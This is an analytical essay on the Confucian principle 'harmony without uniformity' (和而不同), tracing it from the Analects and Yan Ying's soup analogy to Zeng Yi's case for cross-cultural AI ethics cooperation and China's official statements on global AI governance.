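# "Harmony without uniformity" (和而不同) as a Confucian principle for global AI ethics

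## What the Confucian saying means

"Harmony without uniformity" (和而不同, *he er bu tong*) is a saying from the *Analects*, the collection of remarks and conversations that followers of Confucius (551–479 BCE) compiled. It describes how a good person gets along with others. Today, the Chinese AI scientist Zeng Yi uses it to argue that countries can cooperate on AI without first agreeing on values, and the same idea recurs throughout China's AI diplomacy.

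The saying is part of a twelve-character sentence in the *Analects*, numbered 13.23 in modern editions: 君子和而不同,小人同而不和. In Eno's translation (*The Analects of Confucius*, 2015), the exemplary person "acts in harmony with others but does not seek to be like them", whereas the petty person "seeks to be like others and does not act in harmony". *He* (和) is harmony, a working combination of different things. *Tong* (同) is sameness, which between people means mere agreement or conformity. The exemplary person (*junzi*, 君子, originally a nobleman's son) is Confucius's term for someone of cultivated character, regardless of birth. The petty person (*xiaoren*, 小人) thinks of advantage and of pleasing whoever matters.

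Both *he* and *tong* work as verbs in the sentence, which is easy to miss when they are translated as English nouns. Translators also have to decide whether the phrase states a fact or an aim. *和而不同* (2026), a short note on a Columbia University website, compares "alike but different", which describes how things are, with the more common "harmony in diversity", which could be a goal.

Two nearby passages in the *Analects* help clarify the idea. In 13.24, a disciple asks about a person whom everyone in the village loves. Confucius answers that this is not good enough, and that it would be better if the good villagers loved him and the bad ones hated him. In 13.15, a duke asks whether a single saying can destroy a state, and Confucius cites a ruler's boast that the best thing about ruling is that nobody contradicts him. Confucius says this does no harm if the ruler is good, but if he is bad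 and nobody contradicts him, the state is close to ruin.

### Soup, music and a minister who disagrees

Confucius does not explain the contrast between *he* and *tong*. For that, readers turn to two speeches by other men.

The earlier speaker is Shi Bo, a court scribe in the last years of the Western Zhou dynasty, which fell in 771 BCE. In the *Guoyu* (Discourses of the States), he tells a nobleman that he expects the royal house to decline because its king has given up harmony for sameness. He says 和实生物,同则不继, meaning that harmony produces things while sameness leads nowhere. 学习强国's *和实生物* (2024), an entry from a Chinese Communist Party study platform, gives his reasoning: balancing one thing with a different thing is harmony, and things grow from it, but when like is added to like, it can only be thrown away once the supply runs out. China Youth Daily's *声一无听,物一无文* (2026) translates his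 illustrations: a single note makes no tune, a single colour makes no pattern, a single flavour makes no meal, and a single thing "has nothing to compare with". Shi Bo therefore defends difference mainly for what it produces, rather than as a matter of tolerance.

Yan Ying, a minister of the state of Qi, makes the better-known comparison. The *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle of the period, records it under the twentieth year of Duke Zhao (522 BCE). *Mixing water with water* (2013), a post on the history blog Frog in a Well, gives the Chinese text with David Schaberg's translation. The duke of Qi is back from a hunt when a courtier named Ju gallops up to join him. The duke remarks that only Ju is in harmony with him. Yan Ying replies that Ju is merely the same as the duke. In Yuri Pines's translation, quoted in another post on the blog, Ju "conforms".

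The duke asks whether harmony differs from uniformity, and Yan Ying compares harmony to making soup. A cook prepares fish and meat with water, fire, vinegar, minced meat, salt and plums, making up for whatever is lacking and toning down whatever is too strong. In the same way, a minister points out any fault in what the ruler approves, so that the plan becomes sound, and any merit in what the ruler rejects. Ju just says yes when the duke says yes and no when the duke says no, and Yan Ying objects that if you "complement water with water, who could eat it?" He also compares harmony to music, in which high and low, fast and slow, and hard and soft complete one another.

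So the difference that Yan Ying praises includes dissent inside a government, and he says so directly to the duke, whom he is correcting. The same entry opens with a smaller case of dissent. During the hunt, the duke had waved a bow to summon a gamekeeper, and had him seized when he didn't come. The duke let him go after he explained that earlier rulers summoned gamekeepers with a leather cap and that he had seen no cap.

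The dissent Yan Ying describes is still narrow. An office-holder tells a ruler what is wrong with the ruler's decisions in order to improve them, and Yan Ying promises calm administration and a people with no wish to struggle. He does not mention rival parties or public criticism. The passage reasonably supports the view that a government without internal disagreement is unhealthy, but a right of ordinary people to oppose their rulers would need further argument.

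### How scholars read it

Modern philosophers mostly stress the cook's activity. In *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, Chenyang Li (2008) describes Confucian harmony as something people produce by continual effort out of elements in "creative tension", each of which limits the others and also gives them room to flourish. He denies that it is "perfect agreement". On his account, the parties create order by adjusting to one another rather than by fitting into an order fixed beforehand. Li allows that harmony needs some sameness. He also cites the Confucian thinker Xunzi, who distinguishes joining with others in goodness, which is reasonable accommodation, from joining with them in wickedness, which is fawning. On this reading, harmony must meet a moral standard, so peace kept by going along with wickedness would not count as harmony.

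*The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State* (Wong, 2025) examines how much disagreement harmony can allow. It treats accommodation as a value in its own right and compares *he* (harmony) with *agon*, the Greek idea of contest. In David Wong's philosophy, accommodation is roughly the commitment to stay on constructive terms with people whose moral views conflict with one's own.

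Other scholars question the simple opposition of good *he* and bad *tong*. *How to Unite a Society with Divisions and Differences* (He, 2020) disputes the usual translation of *tong* as sameness or unity, and examines two early texts in which *tong* is a political ideal. One is the chapter of the *Liji* (Book of Rites) that describes *datong* (大同), the "great *tong*", a perfected society. Since the tradition could use *tong* to name its best society, it was plainly not hostile to everything the word covers. Confucius and Yan Ying condemn something closer to servile agreement than to unity as such. Soffel observes that people sometimes treat harmony as the ruling theme of Confucianism, especially in intercultural discussion, and gives Li as an example. Li concedes that the *Analects* does not elaborate on the concept, which is some reason not to base an account of the whole tradition on one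 sentence.

The same sources also describe a more hierarchical harmony. In the *Xunzi*, social divisions lead to harmony, harmony to unity, and unity to strength. Li reports that in the *Liji*'s account of family harmony, the husband should be appropriate and the wife deferential, and he calls the inherited view of women biased. He adds that Chinese rulers, from ancient times to the present, have often suppressed individuals for the sake of the state in the name of social harmony, which he regards as a betrayal of the classical idea. A liberal critic could reply that if individuals are expected to find their good within the good of the whole, they have little to appeal to when a ruler defines the whole.

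### From persons to states

Confucius does not mention states in 13.23, but China Youth Daily's *求同存异*, a bilingual glossary entry on seeking common ground, describes him as stressing "harmony without uniformity" between states as well as between people. Later Confucian tradition does connect personal conduct to political order. In the *Great Learning*, a person cultivates his own character, then manages the family, then puts the state in order, and finally brings peace to "all under Heaven" (*tianxia*). But Li points out that in the time of Confucius and his successor Mencius, this phrase meant largely China itself, then split into small states, and that the peace many of those states sought was unification into one large nation. Nobody who applies the saying to today's sovereign states wants them to merge, so this use extends the old idea and needs its own justification.

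Part of this idea extends easily to relations between countries. Like Ju, a government that votes with a powerful patron on every resolution contributes little. A declaration that every country signs because it commits none of them to anything also adds nothing, like water added to water. Countries that regulate differently can learn from each other's failures, much as Shi Bo would expect.

Yan Ying's soup has a cook who tastes it and decides whether it needs salt, and his court has a ruler who hears the minister and then decides the matter. States have no common superior, so they need a procedure for adjusting their differences and a way to proceed when it fails. They also need a shared purpose, which Yan Ying could assume between a duke and a minister who both wanted Qi well governed. Harmony also requires leaving some things out, as every recipe does, but the saying alone doesn't specify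 what to exclude. The *Analects* leaves that judgement to the exemplary person, whose character few governments could claim to have.

When the saying is applied to states, each state counts as a single ingredient, and "different" no longer covers the differences within it. A government can then praise variety among countries while allowing very little at home, without contradicting the saying read this way. That would be clearly inconsistent by Yan Ying's standard, which he framed for a government's own councils.

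### Diplomatic use before AI

Chinese philosophers had extended the saying from people to cultures well before anyone applied it to AI. In *文化的多元共处*, an essay on the coexistence of cultures, the Peking University philosopher Tang Yijie (汤一介, 2019) offers it as a remedy for two opposite errors. One is the belief of some Western theorists that the West is still the centre. The other is a defensive nationalism in newly independent or reviving nations, which among some Eastern scholars has become a belief that the East is the centre.

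Chinese leaders applied the saying to relations with the United States. President Jiang Zemin said on a visit there in 2002 that harmony promotes coexistence and shared prosperity (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Premier Wen Jiabao defined the saying more fully at Harvard in December 2003 as "harmony without sameness, and difference without conflict", in a speech that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Turning Your Eyes to China*. Wen thought this outlook could help resolve international disputes. President Hu Jintao called for a "harmonious world" at the United Nations in September 2005, using the word harmony without the contrast with sameness. *Building a 'Harmonious World'* (Zou, 2012) examines this call.

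The Carnegie Endowment links this way of thinking to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which Chinese leaders introduced in the 1950s and which include non-interference in other countries' internal affairs. The fit is imperfect because Yan Ying's minister achieves harmony by telling the ruler where he is wrong, and a government that criticized other governments in this way would be accused of interference.

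President Xi Jinping quoted Yan Ying in a speech in Paris on 27 March 2014 at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Xi (2014), in *Speech by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, said the Chinese had long understood "harmony without uniformity". The phrase is 和而不同 in the Chinese text, which Koolearn (2014), an English-teaching website, prints beside a translation. Xi did not name Confucius there. He quoted the soup, the music and the closing questions about water and the single instrument, but skipped the lines in between about the ruler, the minister and Ju. He used the closing questions, which Yan Ying had asked to criticise a yes-man, to argue against a world with "only one lifestyle, one language, one kind of music". The omission removes the part that would have applied to a government's treatment of its own critics, but it is not proof of his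 motive, because a speech about civilisations has no particular need of a passage about ministers.

*A Peaceful, Friendly and Civilized Lion*, an analysis of Xi's speeches on that European trip, treats the appeal to diversity as part of Beijing's growing readiness to demand that other nations respect one-party rule. That reading is compatible with the generous one, because a government can reasonably ask for respect for different civilisations and do so partly to protect itself.

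### Pluralism, relativism and interoperability

Arguments about the saying often blur three ideas.

Ethical pluralism is the view that several value systems can be reasonable at once, within limits. A pluralist can respect both strict and lenient parents and still say that starving a child is wrong. Li uses this kind of value pluralism in *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006) to justify harmony as an approach to world politics.

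Relativism is the view that no value system can be judged from outside the culture that holds it. A relativist who visits a village that keeps its girls out of school may dislike the custom but has no neutral ground from which to call it wrong. Confucius was not a relativist, since the whole of 13.23 ranks one kind of person above another. Modern uses of the saying are harder to classify. Xi told UNESCO that "No one civilization can be judged superior to another", which sounds relativist, but he also said that all civilisations have shortcomings, which implies a standard for judging them. In *从和谐与差异视角看中西文明交流互鉴*, an essay on exchange between Chinese and Western civilisations, Han Zhen (韩震, 2025) contrasts the saying with Western attempts to erase differences by means of "universal values", which Han says often grew out of particular Western conditions. But Han also says that ideologies can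 be advanced or backward, which a consistent relativist could not claim.

Interoperability is the ability of different rules or technical systems to work together without being identical, and it involves no claim about values. A letter posted in Kenya reaches Norway, although the two postal services set their own prices, because each accepts the other's mail on agreed terms. Interoperability may be the easiest of the three for diplomats to negotiate. It also requires less than Yan Ying did, since two postal services can exchange letters without correcting each other's mistakes.

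## Zeng Yi's case for cooperation without shared values

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on AI modelled on the brain. He also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to LCFI, a Cambridge research centre, he has served on China's national committee for AI governance and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. CGTN's *Expert*, a Chinese state television report from October 2025, names him as a member of the UN's AI Advisory Body.

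### The argument of the 2021 essay

In February 2021 Zeng published an essay called *Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence is not a Zero-Sum Game*. The newspaper Guangming Daily had printed a shortened Chinese version on 20 January. Zeng complains that some countries fear for their lead in AI and that others face isolation as a result. Near the end he recommends "seeking harmony without uniformity", along with mutual support in hard times. His reasoning comes down to four steps:

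1. AI is not a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins another must lose. Countries that share research can all gain from it.
2. Countries differ in their values and cultures, and they have not resolved those differences.
3. Cooperation across cultures still works as long as the parties agree on how to handle specific issues.
4. So countries do not need a common doctrine before they start to cooperate.

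Zeng compares AI with brain science. Working out how the brain produces intelligence may take centuries, so neuroscientists set up the International Brain Initiative to coordinate national projects and share data. He makes the same case for open-source AI, where contributors anywhere can find a security hole and fix it for everyone. In his most concrete example, some Chinese schools and universities adopted AI that read students' facial expressions in class, then suspended it after education departments and members of the public objected. Within months, Zeng writes, similar cases appeared in the United States and some European countries, which had taken little notice of what happened in China.

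The school case is a good argument for sharing lessons, and it suggests that people in China and the West object to some of the same things. It is weaker evidence that governments will share whatever gives them an advantage. A country may refuse to cooperate even when it would benefit, because the other country would gain more. Zeng grants that many people see new models and algorithms as the "strategic high ground" of competition, but argues that sharing results is still the best way to speed up innovation. That may persuade a research laboratory, but a defence ministry that wants to stay ahead of a rival has less reason to accept it, because faster innovation on both sides does not change who leads.

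Zeng assumes that countries share some aims. He calls sustainable development a shared goal of humankind, and he finds the idea of harmony in Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and African thought. But he thinks countries can cooperate without agreeing on why those aims matter or what AI should be. For example, he says people in the West mostly regard AI as a tool, while people in Japan regard it as a companion and almost a member of society.

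Zeng's argument depends mostly on the third step, which he supports in one sentence, saying that Chinese and British scholars have found such cooperation effective. He is almost certainly referring to a 2020 paper he wrote with colleagues in Cambridge and Beijing.

### The 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) draws on a July 2019 workshop for scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. It names mistrust, particularly between the United States and China, as one of the biggest barriers to cooperation, and argues that misunderstanding contributes more to this mistrust than people often suppose.

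Privacy is their main example. Western commentators often assume that China cares little about it, yet in November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed to meet data privacy standards. Chinese scholars at the workshop noted the reverse mistake of treating the United States as typical of the West, which overlooks how much it differs from Europe on privacy. The paper also discusses China's social credit system, which Western media have often described as a single score for 1.4 billion people. Several scholars instead describe a set of separate schemes, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores.

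The app bans show that the Chinese state protects people's data from companies, but not that it limits its own access to the data, which is what many Western critics have in mind. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disagreements are deep, including those about the relationship between the individual, society and the state.

For these cases they propose agreeing on practices without agreeing on the reasons for them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Two judges may disagree about whether punishment is for deterrence or desert and still agree that a particular burglar should serve two years. The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, overlapping consensus, in which groups with different worldviews support the same norms, each for its own reasons. The paper borrows an example from Charles Taylor. Buddhism and Western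 philosophies disagree about how important the human agent is in the cosmos, but both can support the same human rights.

Another of its examples, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty, is less helpful. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues say that the treaty would have been impossible if practical agreement required agreement on fundamental ethics. But no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and those were the states whose agreement mattered most.

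The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warns that norms everyone accepts for different reasons may become too "thin", with no moral content left. Johnny Søraker, who favours the approach, acknowledges that such agreements might be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply to both that a norm is more robust when several traditions endorse it than when it depends on one. That seems right about the norm as an idea, but less so about a treaty. If each country has only one reason to comply, a country whose new government no longer believes in that reason will leave, and the other countries' reasons won't bring it back.

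The paper is more cautious than Zeng's essay. It calls agreement on practical issues "sometimes possible" where values differ, while Zeng writes as though agreement on specific issues were enough to make cooperation effective. The cautious claim is enough for his conclusion, since a few successes would show that cooperation does not always require a common doctrine. But it gives less reason to hope that countries will agree on the issues that matter most. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think international agreement is crucial in some areas, such as military AI and systems built in one region and used in another.

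The paper's concepts come mostly from Western law and philosophy. The Confucian principle appears in a comment by Zeng that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published with its summary of the paper: "As the Analects by Confucius say, Be in harmony, yet be different." He is plainly referring to Analects 13.23.

### Zeng's position in 2025 and 2026

Gabbott writes in the Noema article *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the paper drew surprisingly little attention outside academic circles. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote it, did follow its advice. AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI development and governance, began with a joint statement they issued at a scientific conference. Both also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. This is cooperation among scholars, who, as the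 2020 paper points out, can work together while strongly criticising each other's governments.

By November 2025 Zeng sounded less hopeful about governments. In a lecture at Peking University, he said that global AI governance was at risk of failure and that countries should look for consensus on specific solutions, such as technical interoperability standards for privacy protection, "instead of pursuing a unified governance paradigm". The wording comes from Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025), a summary of the lecture and the questions after it, and may not be exactly his. The position matches the third step of his 2021 argument, without the Confucian phrase. In 2021 he presented agreement on specific issues as a promising way to begin, but in 2025 he recommended it after observing that the efforts of governments, the OECD, the G20 and the G7 had produced no universally accepted consensus.

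In the same session he defended data sovereignty, meaning that the data AI systems use should stay in the country it comes from. He argued that models such as ChatGPT cannot represent local values because 90% of the content in large language models is in English. This position is in tension with his praise in 2021 for worldwide data sharing in brain research. The two are compatible if, for example, scientists share anonymous brain scans while hospitals keep patient records in the country. A rule that kept all data in its country of origin would end much of the sharing he praised. It would also give each government more control over its residents' data, which would protect local values only if the government chose to protect them.

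Zeng wants every country to take part, and according to Yenching Academy he regards the UN as the only legitimate body in which all of them have equitable representation. A government that distrusts its rivals' values could instead cooperate with countries that share its own. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge (2026) point out in *Global, selective, or both* that governments could in principle combine the two approaches. Zeng also allows for smaller groups. He told CGTN that nobody should expect one platform to solve every problem, and that the G20, BRICS and others could handle their own challenges while the UN brought their efforts together.

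In 2026 Zeng has spoken more about AI's dangers than about differences in values. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he explained why safety should come first in developing AI that surpasses human intelligence. On 30 April he joined Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The scholars warned of existential risks from AI and called for stronger international cooperation, according to I-AIIG (2026), Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Zeng among the leaders of CnAISDA, the AI safety institute that China founded in June 2025.

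These statements fit the earlier argument fairly well. The 2020 paper suggested that countries might find it easiest to agree on outcomes they all want to avoid, since every culture values safety. Countries can oppose human extinction without first agreeing on what human dignity means. But such dangers may require common safety rules, which leave each country less room to do things its own way.

### An invented example: one privacy standard, two reasons

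Zeng's suggestion about privacy standards is easier to judge with an imaginary case. Two countries, Arden and Belmar, want their hospitals to use the same AI system to read X-rays. People in Arden regard privacy as an individual right against everyone, including the state. People in Belmar value privacy because leaked records shame families and help fraudsters, and they look to the state for protection.

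The two health ministries adopt one technical standard without having to decide what privacy is for. Hospitals encrypt the X-rays and hide patients' names before the supplier of the AI system sees them. The supplier deletes its copies after thirty days, and the software logs every access. A supplier that meets the standard can sell in both countries, inspectors in either country can tell when a supplier has broken it, and patients in both are better protected from data theft.

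Then the police in each country ask a hospital to name the patient in an X-ray. In Arden they need a judge's warrant, while in Belmar a ministry official can approve the request and the patient never hears about it. The software logs both as authorised access, so both hospitals comply with the standard, although people in Arden would say Belmar's patients have no privacy from the state. If an Arden citizen falls ill while visiting Belmar, the difference becomes a diplomatic problem.

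The ministries could add a rule that only a court may authorise access, but then they would have to argue about what privacy is for, which they had managed to avoid. They would probably find it easier to require that each log entry include the official's name and the legal ground. Auditors could then see how often the state looks at patients' records, but the requirement would not restrict the state's access.

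Parties that share a rule but not the reasons for it may also extend it to new situations in different ways. Suppose researchers in an epidemic want to re-identify thousands of patients to trace infections. Belmar's officials see no shame or fraud in this and approve it, while Arden's officials see a violation of every patient's rights. Within one country, a court can decide which extension is right, but the two ministries can only negotiate.

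### Do shared principles mean the same thing?

The gap between Arden and Belmar resembles one between real documents. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare eight principles from China's national AI governance committee with seven requirements from an expert group that advised the EU. Both lists include privacy, but Fung and Etienne argue that the European version covers protection from both companies and the state, while the Chinese version is aimed at companies and malicious actors and leaves the state with full access. On fairness, the European list is concerned with discrimination by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese list puts more stress on gaps between regions and on upgrading all industries. The European requirement is that AI "must be fair", whereas the Chinese principle is that developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as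 possible".

Their comparison is more convincing than their explanation. They trace Chinese acceptance of state access to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of family and state. Yet they also report that the Japanese, whose culture they call similar, trust their government less than people in many EU countries do. Political institutions and recent history may explain Chinese acceptance better than Confucianism does. This matters for any appeal to harmony between cultures, because other countries have less reason to respect a difference that a government imposes on its people than one the people would choose.

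The comparison also weakens some evidence Zeng presented three months before his essay. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides for the German Ethics Council from November 2020, Zeng counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide by the end of October, from governments, research institutions, non-profit organisations and industry. None covered more than 70% of the finer topics. He concluded that the proposals should not compete, because they "complete each other". His source was Linking AI Principles, a database he runs. These figures are now six years old. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) counts over 100 frameworks in the same database, and Fung and Etienne cite a different inventory that already listed 160 by 2021. The totals depend heavily on what each compiler includes.

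The 70% figure shows that every document has gaps, which is a fair reason for their drafters to read one another's work, but it does not show that the documents are compatible. A government may omit a topic because it never thought of it or because it wants to avoid restrictions, as a defence ministry might with autonomous weapons. Counting topics also gives the same score to two documents that cover privacy, even if only one protects it from the state.

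Younas, who also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reads the same database more optimistically. He finds "deep ethical convergence" on ten themes, including fairness, transparency, privacy and human dignity. He accepts that people may arrive at fairness through individual rights, Confucian harmony or Islamic ideas of divine justice, and thinks it is enough that they recognise a common question. He describes this as his own interpretation of the database's keywords, so another reader could sort them differently. He also notes that many frameworks refer to or echo one another, which he takes as a sign of dialogue between cultures. It could equally mean that committees under pressure to publish copied from a respected list.

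More recent evidence favours the doubters. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), many participants said that widely adopted AI ethics frameworks often fail to carry over between settings because they contain particular cultural assumptions about harm, fairness and appropriateness. These accounts of personal experience don't measure how often this happens, but they describe the problem Fung and Etienne would predict.

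Zeng's best reply is that his main argument doesn't require the words to mean the same thing. Differences in meaning are part of his second step, and the third requires agreement only on specific practices, which negotiators can write down in enough detail to check. Fung and Etienne reach a similar view. They conclude that the Chinese and European guidelines are complementary, recommend adopting them together, and call for international standards from experts of different cultural backgrounds. The reply works for encryption and deletion dates but not for state access, where the difference in meaning is also a difference in practice.

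### Is harmony one idea?

Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which refer to a philosophy of "optimising symbiosis". According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Zeng explained this as the Chinese principle of harmony, in which all forms of life evolve together rather than in competition. The idea is related to "harmony without uniformity", but it does not quote the saying or address how people should disagree. In his slides, Zeng traces the idea to Confucius and applies it to the family, relations between countries, and relations between humans and AI.

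The slides also compare Confucian harmony with ubuntu, an African philosophy that Zeng sums up as "I am because we are", and with the Japanese *wa*, which is written with the same character as *he* (和). He describes *wa* as implying "a peaceful unity and conformity" in a group whose members put the harmony of the community above their personal interests. But conformity is what Confucius calls *tong*, and the courtier Ju's behavior would fit Zeng's description of *wa*. The slides give the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" a few lines later.

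One could answer that the description is unfair to *wa*. The Seventeen-Article Constitution of 604, traditionally attributed to Prince Shōtoku, opens with praise of *wa* and ends with an instruction that officials discuss important matters with many people rather than decide them alone. Zeng could also say he never meant the three ideas to be identical. In the 2021 essay he writes that different cultures' understandings of harmony enrich the concept, and people who understand harmony differently can still want the same agreement. But then the word itself cannot unite them. If one government takes harmony to mean that a minister should correct the ruler, and another that nobody should disturb the group, they will disagree about what to do with a critic.

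The slides also don't make clear what should happen to differences between countries. Zeng's diagram of a method for global governance includes "Extend Common Views", "Reduce Differences" and "Control Differences", whereas Yan Ying's cook needed the vinegar and the plums to stay different. Zeng could fairly answer that some differences, such as incompatible safety practices, are worth reducing, but he gives no test for deciding which ones.

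## The idea in China's statements on AI to the world

No speech or article has turned up, in Chinese or English, in which a Chinese diplomat or official explicitly applies the Confucian saying 和而不同 to AI. Zheng Zeguang, China's ambassador to Britain, did not use it in the article for The Times described in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), or when he wrote about AI again in 2025. Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, did not use it in a long speech in August 2026. An example may still exist, since Chinese diplomats give hundreds of speeches a year. But the saying is not one of their stock phrases on AI, and they express the idea they share with Zeng Yi in other words.

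In CGTN's *Harmony, not uniformity* (2025), the Icelandic diplomat Ragnar Baldursson describes Chinese negotiators as following the saying in diplomacy generally, by looking for common ground and accepting that each side may read the terms differently. President Xi Jinping used a related phrase about AI when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for a garden of civilisations that is 各美其美、美美与共, meaning that each values its own beauty and all share in it. NUDT (2026), a text from China's National University of Defense Technology, pairs this phrase with "harmony without uniformity" as principles that China has long embraced.

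The sociologist Fei Xiaotong coined the phrase in 1990. His full version ends with 天下大同 (the whole world in *datong*, the "great *tong*" of the Book of Rites), which Xi left out. Xi also quoted a proverb, "A single string cannot make music", which is close to the closing question of Yan Ying's speech about soup and music.

### What is to be common and what may differ

Four official texts show how the idea has developed. Xi presented the first, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. The second is *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), delivered in New York on 25 September 2025 at the launch of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The third is Xi's Shanghai speech. The fourth is *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), delivered in Xi'an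 on 21 August.

| Text | To be common | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Human control of AI, testing according to risk, and "humanity's common values" | National laws, policies, practices and social systems |
| Ma, September 2025 | The UN Charter, and a framework and standards with broad consensus | Countries' size, strength and wealth, none of which should reduce their say |
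| Xi, July 2026 | Human control, common values, and a governance framework agreed soon | Civilisations and national cultures |
| Sun, August 2026 | Common values and "universally accepted international rules" | Histories, cultures, social systems, and the languages of AI models |

Under the Initiative, anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. A Chinese company selling a chatbot in Norway would follow Norwegian law, and an American company selling one in China would follow Chinese law, including the law on what the chatbot may say. Countries would share the rule about whose law applies, while their laws could differ as much as their governments like. The rule works for a product sold in a particular country. It works less well for a model that anyone can download and run, and in the same document China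 asks developers to make AI available on open-source terms.

Ma's first principle, sovereign equality, is mostly about who takes part. He said all countries have the right to develop AI and to contribute to decisions about it on an equal footing. He was claiming an equal say for every country over the common rules, not a right to depart from them.

Sun came closest to Zeng's position. He said that AI should not reflect only one region's civilisation or one country's culture. As his main practical example, he said that China helps other countries build models based on their own languages, and that these models have overcome the shortage of digital text. This addresses part of Zeng's complaint that large language models learn mostly from English. But a model fluent in Lao can still reflect the judgements of the people who trained it, wherever they did so.

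Over these three years, the officials also appear to have become more impatient for a common framework. The Initiative recommended "a gradual approach", and Ma spoke of "gradually building" a framework, but Xi wanted one "at an early date". Whether the officials have also become more ambitious is harder to judge. A month after Xi's speech, Sun spoke of universal acceptance, which would require every government to agree. The English text of Xi's speech has "consensus-based", but the Chinese has 具有广泛共识, "with broad consensus", which is roughly what Ma had asked for and would allow a few governments to stay outside.

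### Common values and different civilisations

In Shanghai Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and then that humanity's common values must shape the values of AI. The Initiative lists six: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Chinese officials distinguish these from the "universal values" that Han Zhen criticised as products of particular Western conditions. Xi reconciled the list with diversity in the usual way in July 2021, when he told a meeting of political parties to be broad-minded about how different civilisations understand these values. On that view, civilisations share the names of the values but may differ on what they mean.

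The position is coherent, but it gives developers little guidance. Suppose two countries agree that AI must respect freedom. One government requires chatbots to answer questions about its leaders' failures, and the other requires them to refuse. Each can claim to respect freedom as its own civilisation understands it. The agreement rules out neither practice, and people in the second country who understand freedom differently from their government cannot use the agreement to object.

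A Xinhua commentary of 20 July 2026 instead calls for AI that reflects the 最大公约数 of the values that people in all countries accept. English speakers would say "common denominator", but the Chinese term literally means "greatest common divisor", the largest number that divides several others exactly. For 12 and 18 it is 6, and adding 35 reduces it to 1. Similarly, adding a country can shrink the overlap in values or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. Defined this way, the common values have real content, though perhaps not much.

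A more generous reading combines the two, with a small shared core and local additions. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, quoted in the commentary, supports this reading because it calls for AI that adapts to different cultural settings. The difficulty is deciding what belongs in the core, which neither Xi nor Sun specifies beyond naming the values and requiring human control.

China's call for common rules also seems to conflict with its support for difference. At the UN in September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the world has only "one system and one set of rules", with the UN at its core. He then said that judging solely by one's own values creates artificial divisions. Chinese leaders usually explain the "one set of rules" as the basic norms of the UN Charter, which include the sovereign equality of states, so the shared rules largely protect differences between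 states.

Under China's approach, however, new rules specifically for AI would depend on governments' consent. The Initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making", so a government that objects strongly enough can keep a rule from being adopted. This makes sovereignty and universal rules compatible by definition, but it also means that such rules will exist only where no important government objects to them.

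The Foreign Ministry's legal adviser, Ma Xinmin, expects disagreement over AI. In a 2024 speech, partly translated in Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*, he named four contests that global AI governance has to balance, including one between regulatory concepts and another between data sovereignty and data sharing. The blog translates his word 争 as "battle", though "dispute" would also work.

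Interoperability reconciles common rules with national differences as long as the rules are technical. In Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao Qian accepts that countries will regulate AI according to their own political systems and legal traditions, but warns that without more interoperability they could end up with conflicting standards and duplicated compliance work. Two regulators could, for example, agree on one form for reporting AI accidents, or accept each other's laboratory tests, and still set different penalties. Interoperability doesn't resolve the disagreement between two countries that differ about freedom. Their governments could use a shared format to record that a chatbot refused to answer, but they would still disagree about whether it should have refused.

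### A study of 794 speeches

Vagueness is useful to the diplomats who promote the common values if each government may decide what those values mean. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) argue in *Framing AI at the UN* that the vagueness is deliberate. They used the website of China's mission to collect the Chinese texts of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They labeled passages with seven themes, including development, governance, security and AI, and counted how often two themes appeared in the same passage.

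AI was a small subject, appearing in 322 of about 8,450 marked passages (3.8%), compared with 2,764 for development. AI overlapped with another theme 412 times, including 165 times with development, 121 with governance and 54 with security. It overlapped with the category for hegemony and the West only seven times, or eight if references to the United States are included. So Chinese diplomats at the UN mostly present AI as something poorer countries need, and rarely tie it to rivalry with the United States in the same passage.

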